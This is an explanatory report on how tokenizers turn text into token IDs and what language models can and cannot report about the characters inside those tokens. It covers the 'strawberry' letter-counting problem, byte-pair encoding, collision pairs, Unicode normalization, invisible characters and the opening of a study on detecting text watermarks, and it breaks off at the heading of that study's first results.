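# What Language Models Can Report About the Characters Inside Their Tokens

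## How typed text becomes tokens

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Companies train such models on a large part of the public web and build chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini on them. Many people have asked these chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but until recently the models confidently gave a wrong number, as Barolo recounts in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). They usually answered two, according to Rabe, Clymo and Dong in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Many newer models do better on this exact question, though Rabe and colleagues report that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of it.

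Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the sentence "How many R's are in strawberry?" as eight ID numbers: 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30. The seventh stands for the word "strawberry" together with the space before it, but the number itself doesn't show that the word contains three r's.

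### Characters, bytes and word-like pieces

Suppose someone types "strawberry" with nothing before or after it. The computer stores the word as numbers, at this stage one for each letter. Unicode, the standard that covers more than 150,000 characters from the world's scripts, assigns every character a number called its code point. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* gives U+0061 as the code point for "a" in any font; "r" is U+0072.

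To save the text, the computer writes each code point as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all web pages use an encoding called UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for "ñ", three for most Chinese characters and four for many emoji. The word "strawberry" therefore takes ten bytes, which in base 16 are 73 74 72 61 77 62 65 72 72 79. At this stage a program can easily count the r's by looking for the byte 72, which appears three times.

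The tokenizer then processes the text in several steps, which Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation describes for a widely used software library. A normalizer may clean up the text, a pre-tokenizer splits it into word-like pieces, a core algorithm cuts those pieces into tokens and maps them to IDs, and a last step can add special markers.

The normalizer is optional. It can convert the text to one of Unicode's standard forms or put everything in lower case. Lower-casing turns "Strawberry" and "strawberry" into the same string before the model runs, but leaves our lower-case example unchanged. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) points out that such changes, along with merging different kinds of blank space, make most tokenizers irreversible, so nobody can recover the original text with certainty from the output. The documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's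 tokenizer, however, describes its method as reversible and lossless. A person with the vocabulary list can look up token 101830 and read its letters, but the model works only from the number.

The pre-tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation, usually leaving each space attached to the front of the word that follows it. It may also split long numbers. GPT-4's rules split "1337" into "133" and "7", as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) note in *TokSuite*, a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. In most tokenizers, no token can span two of these pieces, so even a pair of words as common as "New York" never becomes a single token. The word "strawberry" passes to the next stage as one piece.

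### Byte-pair merges

Byte-pair encoding is the algorithm most often used to split text into tokens. It began in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* because translation systems at the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with any word outside it. They proposed building rare words from smaller units that the system already had.

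Developers first run a training phase, once, on a large collection of text. The procedure starts with single characters as its only units. It counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and counts again. *Words and Tokens* works through a corpus of six words:

set new new renew reset renew

The pair "n" and "e" occurs four times, once in each of the two copies of "new" and the two copies of "renew". The pair "e" and "w" also occurs four times, but the textbook takes "n" and "e" first. In the table below, ␣ stands for the space at the front of a word.

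| Merge | Pair joined | Times it occurs | New unit | "renew" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne | ␣ r e ne w |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new | ␣ r e new |
| 3 | ␣ + r | 3 | ␣r | ␣r e new |
| 4 | ␣r + e | 3 | ␣re | ␣re new |
| 5 | ␣ + new | 2 | ␣new | ␣re new |
| 6 | ␣re + new | 2 | ␣renew | ␣renew |

After six merges, "renew" and its space have gone from six units to one. The procedure has also produced a unit that looks like the English prefix "re-", although it only compares counts.

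The developers choose how many merges to make, usually enough for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters, so they can tokenize any text, using single bytes where no merge applies.

To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them during training, regardless of how often each pair occurs in the new text. For example, the toy corpus does not contain "newest" with a space in front. Merges 1 and 2 build "new", merge 5 attaches the space, and no other merge applies, so the result is the single token ␣new followed by separate tokens for e, s and t. Similarly, Sennrich and colleagues show that merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

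Developers accept this loss of visible letters because grouping bytes into tokens saves computation. OpenAI puts the average at about four bytes per token, so a model that read single bytes would have to process about four times as many items for the same text. Some models do read single bytes, including ByT5, whose tokenizer Altıntaş and colleagues compare with others. ByT5 has a vocabulary of only 259 entries and would receive "strawberry" as ten units.

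### How real tokenizers split "strawberry"

GPT-4 uses a tokenizer named cl100k_base, with about 100,000 tokens. Rabe and colleagues list how it treats the word in various settings, including these:

| Typed text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| strawberry | str, aw, berry |
| Strawberry | Str, aw, berry |
| STRAWBERRY | ST, RAW, B, ERRY |
| (strawberry | (str, aw, berry |

The word "strawberry" is split into three tokens, with one r in the first and two in the last, rather than into "straw" and "berry" as an English speaker might expect. The blog post *strawberry tokenisation* originally gave the two-part split and corrected it in December 2025. The model receives the tokens as three ID numbers, which change if the text includes capital letters or an opening bracket.

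A space before a word can also change how it is split. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, o200k_base, the word with a space before it is the single token 101830 from the question above. Documentation for a third-party software library, *tiktoken 3.8.1*, lists the same vocabulary for OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, so those models also receive the whole word as one number when the question is worded in the usual way. *Words and Tokens* gives another example from GPT-4o, where "anyhow" after a space is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how".

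Nothing in the numbers shows that two tokens are related. Simon Willison, a programmer who built a tool for exploring the tokenizer of the older GPT-2, shows that it assigns 464 to "The" and 262 to "the" with a space before it. Rabe and colleagues found eleven versions of "apple" among the tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary. To spell the word reliably, a model has to learn its letters separately for each version.

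### From ID numbers to an answer

Inside the model, each ID number always selects the same row of a large table, whatever the sentence. The row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model predicts text better. Barolo explains that tokens appearing in similar contexts usually get similar vectors, so "cat" ends up nearer to "dog" than to "democracy". In an ordinary model, nobody adds a token's spelling to the table. Rabe and colleagues propose, as a change to standard practice, mixing a code for a token's first sixteen bytes into its embedding.

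The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every token position, drawing on the vectors at other positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Barolo, who calls these vectors "dynamic embeddings", gives the example of "bank". The word starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about depositing money, but its hidden states are very different by the end of the stack. In principle, the layers could add information about spelling in the same way that they add information about rivers.

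Researchers cannot tell by looking at a vector whether it carries such facts, so they train a probe, a small, separate classifier that learns to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. To test for the letter r, they might collect the embeddings of several thousand tokens, label each one by whether the token contains an r, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does clearly better than guessing on the held-out tokens, the vectors carry some information about r. The probe's score does not show whether the model uses that information when it answers a question.

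At the last position the model converts its final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), a study of simple questions about words, describes the step formally. The tokenizer supplies a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₘ, and the model predicts the next one from a learned distribution P_θ, where θ stands for everything that training has set. In symbols, the model computes

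P_θ(xₘ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₘ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, building the answer one token at a time. No step in this loop is a counting procedure. If the model replies "2" straight after the question, that means only that the token for "2" was a likely continuation.

Because a model's output also consists of tokens, the model can spell out a word and then use the separate letters in later steps. If it begins its answer with "s t r a w", the spaces keep the letters from merging into "str" or "straw". *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) tested how different separators affect the split. GPT-4o's tokenizer groups an unbroken run of letters into tokens of two to four letters each. With simple separators, a letter often merges with the separator next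 to it, so that a space plus "r" becomes one token, but each such token still contains only one letter. Quotation marks and commas around every letter give each letter its own token. The model can then count r's by finding the tokens that stand for r.

However, the model wrote those letters itself. The user's text supplied only one or three tokens. If the model writes "s t r a w b e r y" and counts the r's correctly, it will get two.

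A spelling report is any statement a model makes about the characters in a string, such as which characters it contains, how many there are, what order they are in, or whether a particular one is present. *LLM The Genius Paradox* asked various models four questions of this kind about 500 randomly chosen words. For "strawberry", the correct answers are that it has three r's, contains the substring "raw", has ten characters, and has eight distinct characters. A model can answer all four questions fluently, rightly or wrongly, after receiving the whole word as a single number. It may be using letters it has just written out, or information about the token that was stored during training. It may also be repeating an answer from its training text, or giving the sort of number that usually follows such a question. The answer can be worded the same way in every case, so the wording alone doesn't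 show what the answer is based on.

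## Four cases: characters discarded, unlearned, unused or used

Whether a model can answer a question about a character depends on what happens to the information about that character. The tokenizer may discard it, training may never teach the model the spelling, the information may be in the model's internal vectors without affecting the answer, or the model may use it to answer.

A *discarded character* is a character difference that the tokenizer removes before the model runs. For example, if a tokenizer lowercases all text, nothing inside the model can depend on the capital "S" in "Strawberry".

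A token has an *unlearned spelling* if its ID determines its characters but the model did not learn in training which characters they are. This can happen to a fragment that was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but very rare in the text used to train the model.

Characters are *encoded but unused* when a probe can decode them from the model's internal vectors but the answer does not depend on them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families could count how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models' accuracy stayed close to that, and the Qwen and Gemma models gave one fixed answer, typically "1", almost every time. Yet probes recovered the correct count with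 over 80% accuracy at most layers.

Characters are *used* when the answer depends on them. For example, a model may correctly give "s" as the first letter of "strawberry". If it uses the part of its internal vectors that encodes the first letter, changing only that part from s to b should change its answer to "b".

| Case | Do the tokens determine the character? | Can a probe decode it? | Does the answer depend on it? |
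|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded character | No | No | No |
| Unlearned spelling | Yes | No | No |
| Encoded but unused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each case applies to one fact about one string, not to a model as a whole. The lower-casing tokenizer discards the capital in "Strawberry", but the model may still know and use the number of r's. It may also have learned a token's first letter but not its last.

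### Different strings with the same tokens

The tokenizer T maps a string x to a sequence of token IDs, T(x). Two different strings x and y form a *collision pair* if T(x) = T(y).

The model computes its probabilities from the token sequence alone. For a collision pair and any possible answer a, therefore,

P_θ(a | T(x)) = P_θ(a | T(y))

because the two sides have the same input and the same parameters θ. This is true of every model that uses the tokenizer T, whatever its size and training. Two replies can still differ by chance when the software picks tokens, but that has nothing to do with the difference between x and y.

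This limits how accurate the model can be. Let A(x) be the set of answers that count as correct for x, and A(y) the set for y, and suppose that no answer belongs to both. The model has a single distribution P for the two strings, so

accuracy on x + accuracy on y = P(A(x)) + P(A(y)) = P(A(x) or A(y)) ≤ 1

The sets A(x) and A(y) do not overlap, so the two probabilities add up to the probability of "A(x) or A(y)", which cannot exceed 1. If the model answers "yes, it begins with a capital" 90% of the time, it is right 90% of the time on "Strawberry" and at most 10% of the time on "strawberry", so its average over the pair cannot exceed 50%. If k strings share one token sequence and have k different right answers, the average is at most 1/k by the same reasoning.

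The bound depends on how the grader marks the answers. If "I cannot tell" counts as correct for both strings, the two sets of correct answers overlap and a model can score 100% on each string. The bound is also of little use for ordinary text, where one member of a pair is often far more common than the other. If 95% of the words in a test begin with a lowercase letter, a model that always answers "no capital" scores 95% without receiving any information about capitals. A test for discarded characters therefore needs both members of each pair in equal numbers.

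Information theory gives the same limit. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies a result called the data-processing inequality to the path from a model's hidden state H to its output Y. Let V be the fact in question. The mutual information I(V;Y), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about V. Since V can affect Y only through H,

I(V;Y) ≤ I(V;H)

Later steps can lose information about V but cannot add any. The inequality also covers the earlier step from string to tokens. If V records which member of a collision pair the user typed, the tokens contain zero bits about V, and so do the hidden states and the answer. The paper also uses Fano's inequality, which relates information to the error rate ε. For two equally likely strings, and a model that always names one of them, it becomes

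I(V;Y) ≥ 1 − h(ε)

where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. If I(V;Y) is zero, h(ε) must be 1, which happens only at ε = 1/2.

Anyone looking for collision pairs has to compare complete prompts, because the tokens for a piece of text depend on what surrounds it. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives the example of the separator "-.", which is token 14863 on its own. The same tokenizer encodes the string "a-.-.b" as five IDs, none of which is 14863.

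The argument also holds only if the model has access to the text solely through the tokens. A chat service could pass the user's original string to a program that counts characters and add the result to the prompt. The prompts for x and y would then contain different tokens. This would not work if the model itself passed the string to the program, because the model would have to produce that string from the tokens it had received.

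### Which tokenizers have collision pairs

Let D be the decoder, the function that turns tokens back into text. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) calls a tokenizer exact if D(T(x)) = x for every string x. An exact tokenizer has no collision pairs, because if T(x) = T(y), then x = D(T(x)) = D(T(y)) = y.

Even a tokenizer with an exact core algorithm can lose characters in the steps around it. Gastaldi and colleagues list lower-casing, merging blank space, stripping accents and removing punctuation among these steps. Some tokenizers also replace every character they do not cover with a single "unknown" token, so the model cannot tell those characters apart.

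Developers do not all mean the same thing when they call a tokenizer lossless. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, use the word for a design that satisfies

Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

SentencePiece guarantees that the user gets back the normalized text, which may differ from what they typed. By default, it applies NFKC Unicode normalization, which can, for example, turn the full-width Latin letters found in Japanese text into ordinary ones. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a Turkish tokenizer with a stronger guarantee, that decoding the tokens of any text returns exactly the original. The tokenizer doesn't change case, Unicode form or whitespace, and it passes on characters outside its vocabulary as bytes. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proves a similar result for another design, provided that preprocessing doesn't change the space at the start of the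 text. A check on 206,448 sentences in 204 languages found no failures.

Researchers can also test a tokenizer by encoding texts, decoding them and comparing the results with the originals. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) did this with the first 100 characters of randomly chosen news articles. The GPT-2 and Qwen2 tokenizers passed, but the tokenizer of a small Vicuna model failed. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures the share of texts that come back unchanged and the number of character edits needed to repair the rest.

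Such a test can miss a collision. The lower-casing tokenizer gives "strawberry" and "Strawberry" the same tokens, but only "Strawberry" comes back changed, so a test without capitals would find nothing wrong. A failure does not prove a collision either, because the decoder may have dropped a space that the tokens recorded. To establish that two strings collide, a researcher has to encode both and compare the token IDs.

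The opposite mismatch, where several token sequences decode to one string, is also common. The tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" spell the same word as ten single-letter tokens. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) also calls this a collision, but this report uses the term only for two strings with one token sequence. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) traces some of the errors in more than 11,000 text-replacement trials to strings having several token sequences. Having several sequences cannot hide a character from the model, however, because each one spells the same string.

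### When the tokens determine the letters

When the tokenizer keeps two inputs apart, the layers of a model of the standard design almost never merge them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model starts from random parameters, then with probability one any two different token sequences give different hidden states at the last position, and that ordinary training preserves this. The researchers also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two inputs with the same state. The proof does not cover some deliberate choices, such as rounding the model's numbers to save memory. It also starts from token sequences, so it does not apply to characters that the tokenizer has already removed.

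A distinct hidden state for " strawberry" is enough to identify the token, but the model must also learn the token's spelling, using something like a table from IDs to letters. Boman (2026) shows in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that counting a given letter requires only one number per token in this table.

Write #ₐ(s) for the number of times the character a occurs in the string s. Assume that the decoder works by joining the text of the individual tokens, so that D(z₁ … zₙ) is D(z₁) followed by D(z₂) and so on. Then, for any character a in ASCII, the set that contains the unaccented English letters, the digits and common punctuation,

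#ₐ(D(z₁ … zₙ)) = #ₐ(D(z₁)) + … + #ₐ(D(zₙ))

This holds because the decoded text is the tokens' strings joined end to end. An ASCII character takes up a single byte, so each occurrence of a lies inside exactly one token. Adding up the occurrences token by token therefore counts each one exactly once.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into three tokens, so the sum for r is

| Token | str | aw | berry | Total |
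|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of r's | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-4o's vocabulary has a single token for the word and the space before it, so the table entry for that token is already the answer. A complete table of counts for the 26 lowercase letters would have about 2.6 million entries for GPT-4's vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, though many would be zero.

The result does not hold for every character. For example, a tokenizer can put the two bytes of "ñ" in different tokens. Neither token then contains a complete "ñ", so the sum is zero even though the text contains one.

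It does not extend to every question about English words either. The tokens of "strawberry", which are "str", "aw" and "berry", have 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 characters, the same as the whole word. But they have three, two and four distinct letters, for a total of nine, and the whole word has only eight because r occurs in both "str" and "berry". Neither "str" nor "aw" contains the substring "raw", which begins in one and ends in the other. To answer these questions, a model needs to know which letters the tokens contain and, for the substring, in what order.

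Boman's proposition shows that a model could represent exact counts without receiving letters one at a time. It does not show that any trained model does so, and the paper reports no experiments. A trained model would have to learn the entries from ordinary text, which rarely spells words out, and then add them correctly across several positions.

### The "tokens, not letters" argument

A popular explanation for spelling mistakes can be set out in three steps:

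1. Language models receive tokens, not letters.
2. A model cannot know what it does not receive.
3. Therefore, its answers about spelling are guesses.

The opening premise is true of ordinary models. But when the conversion from text to numbers is reversible, as OpenAI says its own is, the text can still be recovered from the numbers.

The premise that a model cannot know what it does not receive is harder to judge, because "receive" has two meanings. In one sense, a model receives a fact if its input contains enough information to settle it. In this sense the premise is correct for discarded characters, as the accuracy bound shows. If the tokenizer has removed the capital from "Strawberry", no amount of training will let the model detect it, and the model can only guess the more likely form.

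"Receive" can also mean that each letter arrives as a separate item. In this sense the premise is false. Anyone who has learned the telephone country codes knows that a call from 33 comes from France, although the code does not contain the word "France". A model can likewise learn that token 101830 contains three r's. The argument switches between the two meanings. GPT-4o does not receive the letters of "strawberry" as separate items, but it does receive a number that determines them.

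Recalling a spelling is still different from reading it. A person can look at the page again and check each letter, but a model that receives a whole word as one number has to rely on what it learned in training, which may have gaps. If the model never learned a token's spelling, the conclusion that it is guessing can be right, but the reason given for it is wrong. More or better training could teach the model that spelling, but it could never recover a discarded character.

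People sometimes support the argument by pointing out that models count letters better when the user puts spaces between them. Boman notes that adding spaces changes the input string as well as its tokens. An improvement shows that the model is sensitive to how the text is presented, but the original tokens may still have contained all the necessary information.

### Four meanings of "the model knows the letter"

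When people say a model knows or has access to a letter, they may mean that the input determines the letter, that a probe can decode it, that the model uses it, or that the model reports it.

The input can determine a letter even when no probe can decode it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole texts. Each set of hidden states comes from exactly one token sequence, but finding that sequence is a separate problem. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues tries candidate tokens at each position until the model produces a matching hidden state. This recovers the token ID numbers, and a person can then look up the letters in the vocabulary list. The spelling comes from that list, so the model need not know it.

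A probe can mislead researchers in the same way. If it learns to recognize tokens from their vectors, it can memorize the right letter for each one and score well even when the vectors contain nothing about spelling. To prevent this, Datta and colleagues tested each probe only on words and tokens that were not in its training data.

A probe may find information in a model that does not reach the model's answer. In one of the Qwen models that Datta and colleagues studied, probes recovered the letter count with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token, but accuracy was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt. The model chooses its answer there, so some of the information had not arrived where it was needed. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found a similar gap when models counted repeated tokens instead of letters. A probe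 could decode the correct count at every layer while the model gave a wrong number.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it. They can run it on "The number of a's in ada is", replace one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from the same question about "apple", and see whether the answer moves from two towards one. But swapping a whole vector can change the word as well as its letters, so a model that had only memorized "3" as the answer for "strawberry" would also respond to such a swap. Memorization is a realistic possibility, since Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers have trained recent models on exactly this question. A stricter test would change the information about spelling without changing the word's identity.

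Finally, a model can work with the right letters and still report the wrong number. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes tests in which a model wrote lengthy working before saying how many r's are in "strawberry". In one test, the model answered 6, the number of r's in all of its working. In another, with longer working, it answered 8, the number of r's in a recent part of that working. When the researchers forced the final step to use the count for the word itself, the model answered 3 every time.

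## Normalized and invisible Unicode characters

Unicode often has more than one way to store what looks like the same character. The letter "é" has its own code point, U+00E9, but a computer can also store it as a plain "e" followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. Because the code points differ, a search for "café" stored one way can miss "café" stored the other way.

To avoid such mismatches, the Unicode standard defines normalization forms, which are rules for rewriting equivalent strings as the same string. Some tokenizers apply one of these forms first. Any difference the form removes counts as a discarded character, so the accuracy bound for collision pairs applies to it.

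### NFC, NFD and NFKC

NFC joins a letter and its accents into one code point if Unicode has one for that combination. In Kudo and Richardson's example, a capital A followed by a circumflex and a grave accent becomes the single Vietnamese letter Ầ. NFD does the opposite and splits "é" into "e" and an accent. NFKC joins letters and accents as NFC does, but it also replaces many special-purpose characters with ordinary ones, so a superscript ² becomes a plain 2.

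| Form | Character | Code points before | Code points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Ầ | U+0041 U+0302 U+0300 | U+1EA6 |
| NFD | é | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| NFKC | ² | U+00B2 | U+0032 |

NFC and NFD discard very little information. A model whose tokenizer applies NFC can still learn that "café" ends in an accented letter. It cannot determine whether the user's text encoded the word as four code points or five, but few users will ask.

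NFKC discards differences that readers can see. Some hardly matter, such as the one between the joined letters "ﬁ" and a separate "f" and "i", but others change the meaning. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, a DeepMind model whose tokenizer applied NFKC and so turned 2⁵ into 25. The model therefore could not distinguish 2⁵, which is 32, from 25. If a test asked whether each number was greater than 30, Gopher would receive the same input both times and could average no more than 50% across the two questions.

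The change also affected Gopher's evaluation data, because a question containing an exponent became a different question before it reached the model. Rae and colleagues said they would use lossless forms in future, and recommended them for any tokenizer meant to cover all text.

Gopher's tokenizer came from SentencePiece, which applies NFKC by default. Kudo and Richardson included normalization because real text contains many characters that mean the same thing, and earlier systems handled them with hand-written rules that other researchers found hard to reproduce. SentencePiece stores its rules in the same file as the vocabulary, so a tokenizer behaves identically on every machine, even though NFKC can vary between versions of Unicode. Developers can replace the rules with their own.

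Kudo and Richardson note that SentencePiece's "NFKC" normalization implements only a subset of the standard. When a letter carries several accents, full NFKC sorts them into a fixed order, but SentencePiece does not do all of this sorting. Two strings that the standard treats as equivalent may therefore reach the model as different tokens.

Normalization can also help a model. Altıntaş and colleagues took simple questions that most of their fourteen models answered correctly and rewrote them in ways that changed the tokens. Models with every kind of tokenizer struggled when the rewrite used special Unicode styling, such as letters enclosed in circles. NFKC turns ⓐ into a plain "a", so the model can apply what it has learned about the ordinary letter, but it can no longer report that the letter was circled.

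### Deleted accents and unknown characters

The uncased version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, discards more information than any of these forms. Its tokenizer lowercases all letters, splits accented letters as NFD does, and then deletes the accents. The French words "péché" (sin) and "pêche" (peach) both become "peche". A model that receives "peche" in a sentence about fruit may still infer the correct accent from the rest of the sentence, but it would give the same answer if the writer had left the accent out by mistake.

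Other characters disappear because the vocabulary has no token for them. The tokenizer of Google's T5 cannot represent curly braces, so it replaces each one with the "unknown" token. As a result, "{x}" and "}x{" become the same sequence, which shows that something was on each side of the x but not what it was. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the lack of curly braces makes T5 a poor choice for many programming languages.

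A tokenizer can also skip unknown characters without leaving anything in their place, as does TokenMonster, one of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compare. A string with such a character then has the same tokens as the string without it, so the model cannot detect that a character is missing.

Most of the others avoid the problem by splitting an unknown character into its bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues list the following settings:

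| Tokenizer | Unicode form | Repeated blank space | Zero-width characters | Unknown characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Phi-3, BLOOM, Tekken, Comma | None | Kept | Kept | Split into bytes |
| ByT5 | None | Kept | Kept | Split into bytes |
| Qwen-3, Aya | NFC | Kept | Kept | Split into bytes |
| TokenMonster | NFD | Kept | Kept | Skipped |
| Multilingual BERT | None | Merged | Replaced or removed | "Unknown" token |
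| XGLM | NFKC | Merged | Replaced or removed | Split into bytes |

Only XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022, uses NFKC. GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3 receive 2⁵ and 25 as different tokens, so a wrong answer about the exponent must have a cause other than normalization. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer applies no Unicode normalization form, but it still loses characters because it merges tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces. This makes indented program code hard to interpret.

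Leaving text unnormalized also has a drawback. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a vocabulary can then contain two tokens that both look like "é" but consist of different bytes. The model has to learn the spelling and use of each one separately.

### Measuring what a tokenizer loses

Meister's TokEval suite measures such losses by comparing a text x with x̂, the text that comes back after encoding and decoding. Besides counting exact matches, it computes a character error rate,

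CER = Lev(x, x̂) / |x|

where |x| is the number of characters in the original and Lev(x, x̂), the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

Suppose a 1,000-character article contains one "m²". A tokenizer that applies NFKC normalization returns "m2", so the exact match fails, but the CER is only 1/1,000. According to Meister, many failed matches with a CER near zero suggest small, systematic changes such as normalization, while a high CER suggests a more basic problem with the encoding.

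The CER does not measure how much a change matters. Turning 2⁵ into 25 is one edit in two characters, and in a long document it would barely raise the CER, although the number is now wrong. If a tokenizer applies NFD and the decoder does not recombine the letter with its accent, "é" comes back as two code points. That counts as one substitution and one insertion, so a text consisting only of "é" gets a CER of 2, although it looks the same.

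TokEval also runs sixteen fixed checks on each tokenizer, including whether it covers all bytes and how it handles combining accents, and gives it an overall grade of pass, warn or fail.

### Invisible characters in the token sequence

Language models usually receive characters that readers cannot see. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break and takes up no room on the screen. In UTF-8 it is the bytes E2 80 8B, which a byte-based tokenizer processes like any others. With a zero-width space after "straw", "strawberry" looks the same but has eleven characters instead of ten, and GPT-4o receives different tokens.

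In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) proposed hiding marks made of invisible characters in documents, so that authors could later find out whether a company had fine-tuned a model, that is, trained it further, on their documents. They displayed each of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as "Control" or "Format" in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept the 130 that had no visible effect.

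They then ran the 130 characters through ten tokenizers. First they encoded each character alone to see whether it produced any token. Next they inserted it between the letter "A" and a space and counted how many tokens it added. These are the results for six of the ten:

| Tokenizer | 3 or 4 tokens added | 2 added | 1 added | None added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 106 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
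| Mistral-7B | 118 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 105 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| flan-t5-small | 0 | 0 | 124 | 6 |
| t5-small | 0 | 0 | 124 | 6 (ignored) |

Only t5-small ignored any of the invisible characters, and it ignored just six. The modern tokenizers mostly use several tokens for each one, because they rarely have a token for the whole character and encode its bytes instead. Li and colleagues found that about 22% of the invisible characters added exactly one token, almost the same share as for 1,376 emoji (about 21%).

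The table gives token counts but not token IDs, so it does not prove that a model can tell the characters apart. The doubt is greatest for the two T5 models. Each adds exactly one token for 124 different characters, which would also happen if the tokenizer replaced them all with the "unknown" token, as it does with curly braces. Similarly, Li and colleagues think that flan-t5-small merged six characters into the preceding "A", but the count would be the same if the tokenizer had deleted them. Comparing the token IDs would settle both questions. There is less doubt about GPT-4 and GPT-4o because OpenAI describes its tokenizers as lossless.

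The rest of the study gives stronger evidence that models can use these characters. Li and colleagues built each mark from eight groups of four invisible characters, after single characters had given weak results in early tests. The first five groups formed a "cue" and the last three a "reply". They repeated these groups throughout the marked documents and fine-tuned several models on collections that included those documents. They prompted each model with a passage containing the cue but not the reply, removed the visible characters from its output, and searched the rest for the reply.

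The reply is twelve characters in a fixed order, drawn from an alphabet of 121, so there are 121¹² (about 10²⁵) possible replies, and a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. Li and colleagues still detected 96.7% of the marked collections, with no false alarms. As a control, they ran the same test with marks they had never placed in any training document. To pass, a model must have received the invisible characters, distinguished them from one another and learned their order.

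The same mark appeared many times in these models' training data, often ten or more times in one document. The result shows that invisible characters can reach a model, but it does not show that an ordinary chatbot can name one in a message.

Invisible characters can also reach a model in its original training text. Li and colleagues rebuilt six procedures that developers use to clean web text. Five removed none of the 130 characters, and the sixth, from the Pile dataset, removed seven. When the researchers lower-cased 2,000 marked documents, every invisible mark remained, while marks made by swapping letters for look-alikes disappeared completely.

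### Hellmeier's watermark experiment

If the characters usually get through, a model might be able to report that they are there. Hellmeier (2025), in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, tested this with watermarks, which are messages hidden in a text to identify its owner or source. He hid the words "Secret Message" in a passage of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler, with ten different methods:

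| What the method does | Methods |
|---|---|
| Adds zero-width characters | AITSteg, CovertSYS, StegCloak |
| Replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones | Innamark |
| Adds small spaces between words, sentences and paragraphs | UniSpaCh |
| Adds spaces, tabs or line breaks at the ends of lines or of the text | SNOW, Shiu |
| Replaces letters with look-alikes | LookALikes |
| Replaces both spaces and letters | Rizzo, Shazzad-Ur-Rahman |

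The six models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Teuken 7B, a smaller European model. Hellmeier mostly used default settings and did not turn on extra tools, such as code execution. He also left out the encryption that some of the methods offer, so that the models only had to find and decode the characters.

Hellmeier tested the models at three levels, giving them more information at each. At the first, he asked whether the text contained a watermark and required the answer "Yes" or "No". At the second, he named the method and asked for the hidden message, allowing "Unsure" as an alternative. At the third, he also supplied the code that had created the watermark and could extract it.

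#### Detecting a watermark

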